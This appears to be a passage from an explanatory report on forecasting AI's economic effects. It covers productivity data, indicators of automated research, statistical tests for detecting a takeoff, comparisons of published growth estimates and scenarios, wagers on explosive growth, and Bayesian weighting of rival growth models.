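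Furman sees signs of productivity gains from AI, but calls them "debatable and not large". In a July 2026 interview for Feng Difan's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), he said that American labour productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total. At that growth rate, productivity rose by about 14% over the period, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the rise. Furman's preferred forecast is that productivity growth will increase from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, not to 10%.

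Others find even less. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, attributes the productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 to workers having more equipment, and none of it to higher TFP. He calculates that TFP growth turned negative in 2026. Four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, using data mostly from before June. They found that adoption was growing quickly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate generative AI.

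Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab behind the Takeoff Tracker, is more optimistic. In February he said that productivity growth had taken off after doubling in 2025 (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). His argument relies on the "J-curve", in which firms that adopt a new technology become less productive while they learn to use it and more productive later. Furman also sees this pattern. Some firms have hired people to experiment with AI but have gained little so far, while perhaps a tenth have made large gains.

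The J-curve is a good reason not to treat flat productivity as proof that AI will never matter. But a technology that never raises productivity also starts with costs and no gains, so we can't tell from the early part of the curve whether gains will follow. The lab's own tracker still listed productivity growth as neutral several months after Brynjolfsson's statement.

Investment also shows what companies expect. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), which discusses research by the finance professor Jessica Wachter, suggests that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify a trillion dollars of AI spending. The spending alone doesn't reveal whether companies willing to invest that much expect very fast growth or are making a very costly mistake.

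### Measures of automated research

Productivity statistics respond only after firms have adopted AI. In the models of automated research, the first changes happen inside AI companies, so data from those companies could give earlier warning.

According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI published data of this kind in its September 2026 report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. By mid-August, the AI agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Researchers were also running more experiments and delegating more complex tasks. Li and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a measure of research effort, because OpenAI's computing power had also grown and people still had to steer the agents. The count of agent workdays also includes time wasted on bad ideas.

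Companies could also report what share of assigned tasks AI agents complete unaided, but this success rate doesn't measure how much of the research AI does. Researchers choose which tasks to assign, and may give agents harder ones as they improve. Suppose tasks that take a few hours fill a third of a researcher's time, and agents complete half of them without supervision. That frees about 17% of the researcher's time, enough to do 20% more work. The gain is smaller if people have to check the results or if chips for experiments run short.

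Measures like these are still more useful for judging takeoff speed than another quarter of GDP data. It would help to add a measure of results, such as how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and how much research effort each further fall takes. If research effort rises sharply and the pace of progress stays the same, returns to research are low or something else is in short supply. If progress speeds up while the supply of chips is constant, the feedback loop is working.

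### How soon growth data would reveal acceleration

Random variation hides the beginning of any acceleration. Suppose world growth is normally 3% a year and swings by about 1.5 points from year to year. An observer wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and no more than a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration. If the observer knows the normal rate and the exact path that growth would follow in a takeoff, the test needs

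(extra growth in year 1)² + (extra growth in year 2)² + … ≥ (2 × 1.645 × 1.5)² ≈ 24

where extra growth is in percentage points above 3%. The table applies this to three paths from earlier sections. On the first, growth follows a hyperbola with B at 0.55, starting from 3%. On the others, an automated sector starts at 1% of the size of the ordinary economy and multiplies by 2.5 or 4 every year.

| Path | Acceleration detectable after | Growth by then | Time left until the first one-year doubling begins |
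|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 24 years | 5% | 33 years |
| Automated sector multiplies by 2.5 a year | 3 years | 11% | 2.9 years |
| Automated sector multiplies by 4 a year | 2 years | 14% | 0.9 years |

The slow path takes longest to detect but leaves decades to respond. On the sharp path, growth is 6% in the first year, 14% in the second and 42% in the third. The 6% could be an ordinary boom, and statistical agencies take months to publish annual figures, so much of the remaining 0.9 years would pass before anyone saw the 14%.

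Li and colleagues ask the same question about AI research itself. Their observer watches advances arrive one by one and has to decide whether they keep arriving at the same average rate or each advance makes the next arrive sooner by improving the AI systems that do the research. With Chan and colleagues' central values, an advance that doubles capability raises the arrival rate by 31%, while one that adds 1% raises it by 0.4%.

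Let ℓ be the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each advance, which is 0.27 for doublings and 0.0039 for advances of 1%. When ℓ is small and both error rates are 5%, the number of advances the observer needs is about

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

After k advances, the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ. The evidence in a single waiting time is roughly proportional to the square of this increase, so the total evidence after n advances is proportional to ℓ²n³. A reliable decision requires a fixed amount of evidence, which gives the formula.

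The expected time left at the decision, as a fraction of the expected time at the start, is e^(−nℓ). By the formula above, nℓ is proportional to the cube root of ℓ, so Li and colleagues call this a cube-root law. If each advance has an eighth of the effect, the observer needs four times as many advances. The logarithm of the arrival rate then rises only half as much before the decision, so a larger fraction of the expected time remains.

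The exact results below assume that software is doubling every 4.5 months at the start.

| Size of each advance | Advances needed | Capability at the decision, as a multiple of the start | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left | Share of the initial expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 17 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
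| Doubling | 9 | 512 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

If progress consists of many small improvements, an observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time before the model's singularity remains, but if it consists of a few large breakthroughs, the evidence comes almost at the end. A deployment delay would remove the singularity.

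Li and colleagues made the test as easy as possible for the observer, who

- sees every advance and knows exactly when it arrived,
- knows the normal rate of progress and how much each advance would speed it up, and
- knows when the acceleration would have started, and decides only once.

Real observers see papers, experiments and model releases rather than a list of equal advances. If the observer must estimate the normal rate from the same data, Li and colleagues expect detecting an acceleration to take about 59% more advances, though they have not proved this. For doublings, about 2% of the time would then remain, instead of 9%. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of advances guarantees a low error rate.

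However, these limits apply to someone who knows only the arrival times. An AI company can also see how much of its research AI agents do, and can test directly whether adding agents speeds up progress.

### Readings that would separate the paths

Many indicators that could show takeoff is under way can't show how sharp it will be. The growth rate of work that AI does without people is an exception. In the two-sector example, it distinguishes gradual from sharp takeoff when that work is still only 1% of the economy. Carollo and colleagues report that AI model companies have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But these companies also sell tools that help people work, so statisticians would need to separate those sales from sales of AI that works alone.

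In the table, gradual and sharp refer to takeoff in output.

| Indicator | No takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Sharp takeoff | Most useful reading in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output growth | Stays near 3% a year or slows | Spends years between 5% and 20% | Stays near 3% until a year or two before the jump | Several years above 5% without a recovery favour gradual takeoff; growth of 3% excludes neither of the others |
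| Productivity growth | Stays within its past range | Rises for years in many industries | Changes late | A lasting rise in industries that don't make AI equipment |
| Capital share of income | Continues its old trend or levels off | May rise faster, but need not | May change little until late | A faster rise than before 2019, not merely a high level |
| Software and information capital | Continue their old trends | Grow faster as firms automate | May change little if better software runs on existing chips | Weak on its own, since the early 2000s gave similar readings |
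| Long-term real interest rates | Stay within their past range | Rise by several points if investors are confident of takeoff | The same, or no change if investors are surprised | A large rise that other borrowing can't explain |
| Data-centre investment | Levels off or falls | Keeps rising as AI earns more | May rise early or hardly at all | Whether productivity outside the AI industry rises with it |
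| Electricity generation | Grows slowly | Grows faster for years | Changes late | Faster growth that continues after the current building boom |
| Research tasks AI completes unaided | Level off well short of all tasks | Rise while output growth also rises | May approach all tasks before output growth changes | Nearly complete automation of research while world growth is still 3% |
| AI progress with a fixed supply of chips | Steady or slowing | Speeds up over years, or stays steady while firms automate other work | May speed up within months | Shorter and shorter doubling times for software efficiency |
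| Work that AI does without people | Stays small or stops growing quickly | Multiplies by less than about 3.2 a year | Multiplies by more than about 3.2 a year | Its growth rate while it is still about 1% of the economy |

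## Turning several models into one forecast

The models in earlier sections predict anything from ordinary growth to a world economy that doubles every year. To combine them into one forecast, a forecaster has to find out why they differ, decide how much weight to give each, and adjust the weights as data arrive.

### One formula, two answers

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 1% over ten years. In the same year, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at nearly 7%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the formula that both used:

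TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks that firms would find worth automating. The cost saving is how much cheaper AI makes those tasks. The labour share converts a saving on wages into a saving on total costs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
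|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Aghion and Bunel use a higher value for every input. None is more than three times its counterpart, but the differences multiply. On a logarithmic scale, the exposed share accounts for almost half of the gap and the profitable share for a third, so better evidence on those two inputs would resolve most of the disagreement.

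*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists the sources of such numbers. Acemoglu took the 20% and the 23% from two earlier studies, and thought his result might be too high because early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Aghion and Bunel chose their inputs from their own reading of the research, and the formula gives them an extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth a year. They also tried a different method, comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI matches the electrification of Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it matches the American digital boom around 2000, it adds 0.8.

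We can average the two estimates in two ways, but neither gives a number that anyone has forecast. Averaging the answers gives 3.8%, while averaging each input first and then applying the formula gives 2.7%.

The formula also has a ceiling. Suppose AI affects every task, automating all of them is profitable, and the cost of doing them falls to zero. With a labour share of 57%, TFP rises by 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it can't produce explosive growth whatever the inputs. Acemoglu's low estimate is therefore evidence about the next decade only if AI's effects stay small enough for the approximation to hold.

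### Three scenarios without probabilities

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model that covers a wider range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same formula. It multiplies the share of tasks AI affects, the fraction of that work people actually do with AI, and the gain from each use. It measures the gain in logarithms, so the gain has no upper limit.

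In the rest of the model, when AI takes over a piece of work completely, the wages for it go to the owners of capital, and firms want more machines. Displaced office workers have to look for jobs in other occupations, which takes time and raises unemployment. Higher output also funds more research. The model exposes only cognitive work to AI, and it stops in 2030 largely because it leaves out robots.

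| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| US GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues chose these inputs to span the range of published predictions, and they attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The middle column is therefore not a best guess, nor does having three columns give each a one-in-three chance. Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the model, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

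Research contributes surprisingly little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their research effects a probable lower bound, because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario. This is consistent with the small research effect because the model takes the speed of AI progress as given, and that assumption already includes any self-improvement.

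The elasticity of substitution between tasks also explains much of the difference between two results that could be mistaken for separate findings. Jones calculated elsewhere that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19%, a figure Conversable Economist used to argue for modest effects. Yet the extreme scenario, which Jones helped to write, gives 32% when AI does about half of cognitive work. The formula for almost free tasks, from the section on machines that replace workers, gives 19% with an elasticity of 0.2, but 100% with the scenarios' value of 0.5.

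The supply of capital matters almost as much. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21% higher by 2030 instead of 32% if investors respond weakly to higher returns. If capital is available without limit at today's return, GDP is 43% higher.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and a quarter of the complete sets of answers implied growth of about 10% or more. Very few respondents probably had a growth rate in mind when they answered. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it.

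All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and their GDP diverges mostly after 2027. The small effects so far are consistent with both a modest future and the beginning of an extreme one. The share of work that AI does would distinguish the scenarios sooner. In the paper's curves, that share is 1.4% in mid-2026 and roughly 2%, 4% or 7% by the start of 2028, depending on the scenario.

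### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas argue that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI capabilities to keep exploding. They accept that an undergraduate growth model can produce double-digit growth with innocent-looking numbers. Their objection is that such a result needs five assumptions to hold together:

1. Firms automate quickly and throughout the economy.
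2. People keep spending heavily on the things that firms have automated, rather than on messy jobs, personal services or scarce resources.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

If fast growth requires all five assumptions, the case against it is strong. If the assumptions are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 17%. If fast growth requires only two of them, the chance that both are true is 49%. So each assumption is worth checking against models that drop it.

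The fifth, explosive research, is not necessary for a few years of double-digit growth. In the extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15% even though research contributes almost nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% growth with technology fixed, because investment can multiply AI workers. Explosive research matters more for growth that keeps accelerating.

The fourth only has to hold roughly. Suppose the economy would have grown by 15%, but losses from cyberattacks rise from zero to 5% of output that year. Growth falls to 9%. If losses then stay at 5%, output is permanently lower but growth returns to 15%. To hold growth below 10% for a decade, the damage would have to take a larger share of output every year.

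The second depends on the elasticity of substitution. In the earlier example, where 90% of tasks become almost free, the share of spending on those tasks shrinks towards zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth still averages 12% a year over twenty years, even if no workers move. With an elasticity of 0.3, it averages 5%, in which case Moll and Imas are right.

On the third, firms do have to invest, but weak consumer demand need not stop them. In the extreme scenario, total wages are almost exactly the same as they would be without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, who would have to spend or reinvest it. The model has no mechanism by which layoffs reduce demand and cause more layoffs. Imas models this possibility separately in Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and finds that lost wages can push AI-driven growth towards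 the lower end of current forecasts. Growth turns negative only under assumptions too extreme to be likely.

The first assumption matters most. Automation has to be fast, but it does not have to reach the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years without any physical work being automated. Past technologies usually spread far more slowly. To sustain double-digit growth for the rest of Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years, automation would eventually have to reach physical work as well.

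People who expect faster growth mostly dispute the analogy between AI and past technologies. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, quoted in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, argues that factories can make computing hardware much faster than families can raise children, and that software costs almost nothing to copy. No past workforce has grown this way. Potlogea and Ho add that the incentive to automate is enormous, because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation would redirect much of that. In the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that people who work in AI cannot reconcile its capabilities with an economy that stays normal.

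The first two are good reasons to think AI could spread faster than electricity did, but they don't establish that it will by 2030 or 2040. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and concluded that none decisively rules it out, which is consistent with giving it a 5% chance.

In August 2026, Moll backed his view with a bet in which he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak. That peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

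At these odds, the fast side gains on average if the true chance is above 20%, and the other side gains if it is lower. Two groups with different beliefs could therefore agree to bet at 20% without either believing that is the true chance. The exact dividing line may not be 20%, because winners in a boom would already be rich and would value the money less. The economist Bryan Caplan tied the stakes of his separate bet with Barnett, which runs to 2043, to the S&P 500 share index because $2,000 would be trivial if Barnett turned out to be right.

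EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports larger stakes for Moll in November, $80,000 against $20,000, and lists Robin Hanson on Moll's side. The August terms don't mention Hanson. If the account is right, Hanson's position is consistent with his work on growth modes. That work allows for an economy that doubles in weeks but gives no strong reason to expect one by 2033.

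MacAskill would probably win the bet in early 2030 under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, but he would lose in many other takeoffs. If output per person grew by 12% a year from 2029 to 2033, it would rise by 76% in five years, and Moll would still win. The bet is therefore evidence about very fast growth very soon, but almost no evidence about gradual takeoff or anything after 2033.

### Why the forecasts stay apart

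The published estimates that Cunningham lists range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. The list mixes TFP, labour productivity and GDP, covers different regions and periods, and includes model results that their creators don't believe. The 30 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally predict growth that fast in the next ten years. Even so, Cunningham's chart of forecasts shows a real gap between economists, nearly all of whom expect an effect below 3% a year, and people in the AI industry, who expect much more.

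A scenario called AI 2040 goes further still, with output growing by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* grants that the technology may arrive but disputes that the public would tolerate the result, noting that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs.

Discussion has not narrowed the gap. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median AI expert began at 25% and the median superforecaster at 5%. Participants read one another's arguments and could win prizes for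 predicting what the other group would say. At the end, the median expert was still at 25% and the median superforecaster had fallen to 2.5%.

The discussion might have been too shallow, so the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the opposing case to its supporters' satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

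Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people sensibly stay near the beliefs they started with. The arithmetic supports this. To move from 2.5% to 25%, a superforecaster would need evidence 13 times as likely in a world headed for such growth as in a world that isn't. Evidence only twice as likely would move them from 2.5% to 4.9%. A model that predicts explosive growth under some assumptions but not others is hardly any evidence by this standard, since both sides already knew the result depends on the assumptions.

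Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their surroundings to the rest of the economy, and perhaps that they enjoy the mathematics too much. The first suspicion also applies to economists, who have spent their careers studying an economy that grew by 2% a year regardless of what people invented. Each group has good evidence about its own field but little about how AI and the economy will interact.

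Some of the disagreement also disappears when forecasters state their conditions. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10 to 20%, both assuming AI that can do the vast majority of tasks. If each thought there was a 40% chance of such AI by 2050, their unconditional forecasts of explosive growth from it would be 26% and 4 to 8%. Averaging Besiroglu's 65% with a superforecaster's unconditional 2.5% would combine answers to different questions.

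### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who averages a dozen estimates will count some inputs more than once, because many of the estimates share them. According to Cunningham's summaries, an International Monetary Fund study of Europe uses the same 23% and 27% as Acemoglu, with an exposed share of 19.9%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also uses the 23%. A European Central Bank study adopts Acemoglu's framework with its own measure of exposure. If the 23% is wrong, at least three of these low estimates are wrong in the same direction.

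The higher estimates have the same problem. The Bank for International Settlements found that AI could make GDP almost 30% larger after ten years. It assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, based on estimates by Goldman Sachs and by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Its work adds information about how a productivity gain spreads between industries, but not about how large the gain will be.

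Models of research also draw on few sources. Korinek and colleagues use a β of 3.1 for how fast ideas get harder to find, from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use about the same value, and Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 for returns to research is the inverse of 3.1. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell complained that the debate has anchored on one model, by Jones, in which only a shortage of research inputs holds back technology. If something else limits research, as Trammell's work on parallelization suggests, all these models could be wrong at once.

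A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, four estimates are worth 1.2 and ten are still worth only 1.2. Nobody knows the true correlation between growth models, so a practical approach is to group those that share a framework or a key input, give each group one weight, and divide that weight within the group. Acemoglu's descendants would then share one vote.

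### Three models and two more years

Suppose that a forecaster at the end of 2026 has reduced everything to three models of world growth.

- **No takeoff** (weight 50%): growth stays at 3% a year.
- **Gradual takeoff** (30%): growth rises by one point a year, to 4% in 2027, 5% in 2028 and 13% in 2036.
- **Sharp takeoff, later** (20%): growth stays at 3% until a sudden jump, after which output doubles every year. The jump has a 5% chance of starting in any year.

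The weights are judgements made up for this example. The long historical record provides little basis for choosing them, because rival curves fit it about equally well.

Suppose that growth is 3% in both 2027 and 2028. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave those results, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. As in the previous section, growth swings by about 1.5 points from year to year. A result d points away from a model's prediction is therefore e^(−d²/4.5) times as probable as it would be if the model had predicted it exactly. For gradual takeoff, this factor is 0.80 for 2027 and 0.41 for 2028, or 0.33 for both years together. Sharp takeoff predicted 3% growth as long as no jump had started, and it gave two years without a jump a probability of 0.95², or 0.90.

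| Model | Weight in 2026 | Probability of the data, relative to no takeoff | Product | Weight after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Gradual takeoff | 30% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 13% |
| Sharp takeoff, later | 20% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 23% |

Two years of ordinary growth cut the weight on gradual takeoff by more than half. Most of the lost weight goes to no takeoff, and some goes to sharp takeoff, which also predicted ordinary growth for those years.

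The ratio between "never" and "sharp and later" rises only from 2.5 to 2.8. Each year of ordinary growth multiplies the odds of a sharp takeoff by 0.95, so halving them takes almost 14 years. If the jump had only a 1% chance of starting each year, halving them would take 69 years. If the model's jump came after 2040, growth data before then could not be evidence against it. To tell the two models apart sooner, the forecaster needs evidence on which they differ before the jump, such as how much AI research runs without people.

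The update also depends on how narrowly the forecaster defined gradual takeoff. The data count against an acceleration that starts in 2027. A gradual takeoff that starts in 2032 would have lost no probability, because it predicts 3% for both years, as the other models do. A forecaster who leaves out the later start will become too confident that any takeoff will be sharp. One who adds it only after seeing the data has to take its probability from the other models, because otherwise no data could ever count against gradual takeoff.

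### Averages and tails

The three models also give a forecast for 2036, on the assumption that output doubles that year if the jump has started.

| World growth in 2036 | Forecast made in 2026 | Forecast after two ordinary years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 62% | 80% |
| 13% | 30% | 13% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Average | 14% | 12% |
| Median | 3% | 3% |

The average of 14% is a poor summary. It is close to what gradual takeoff predicts, although in 2026 the forecaster thought that outcome less than half as likely as ordinary growth. More than half of the average comes from an 8% chance of output doubling. The average would badly mislead a finance ministry planning next year's pensions, and the median would mislead a safety agency just as badly. A better summary would average the models' probabilities rather than their growth rates, and report the chance that growth passes a few thresholds, such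 as 5%, 10% and 30%.

Forecasters call such a distribution fat-tailed because it gives extreme outcomes a much higher probability than a bell curve around the central estimate would. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use a different method, inferring a fat-tailed distribution from the size of AI investment. In their calibration, a large rise in productivity has a 50% annual probability during a two-year window. Depending on the outcome, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but Wachter and Wachter stress that the risk around this average is substantial. For example, a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 52% growth would have the same average.

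The tail also depends on whether a model's inputs move together. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios have three inputs for the size of AI's effect on TFP. Suppose each input is equally likely to take its modest, substantial or extreme value. If the three are independent, all of them are extreme in 1 case in 27, and the average TFP gain by 2030 is 4.1%. If they always move together, all are extreme in 1 case in 3, and the average is 6.1%. The inputs are probably partly correlated, since AI that can do more tasks will probably also do each one better and spread faster. Simulations that draw every input separately, as many do, therefore tend to underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes.

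The probability of the largest outcomes depends more on the starting weight than on anything in the growth data. If the forecaster in the example had given sharp takeoff 5% instead of 20% and moved the other 15 points to no takeoff, the chance of output doubling in 2036 would have been 2% instead of 8%. Two more years of ordinary growth would also have left that 2% almost unchanged.
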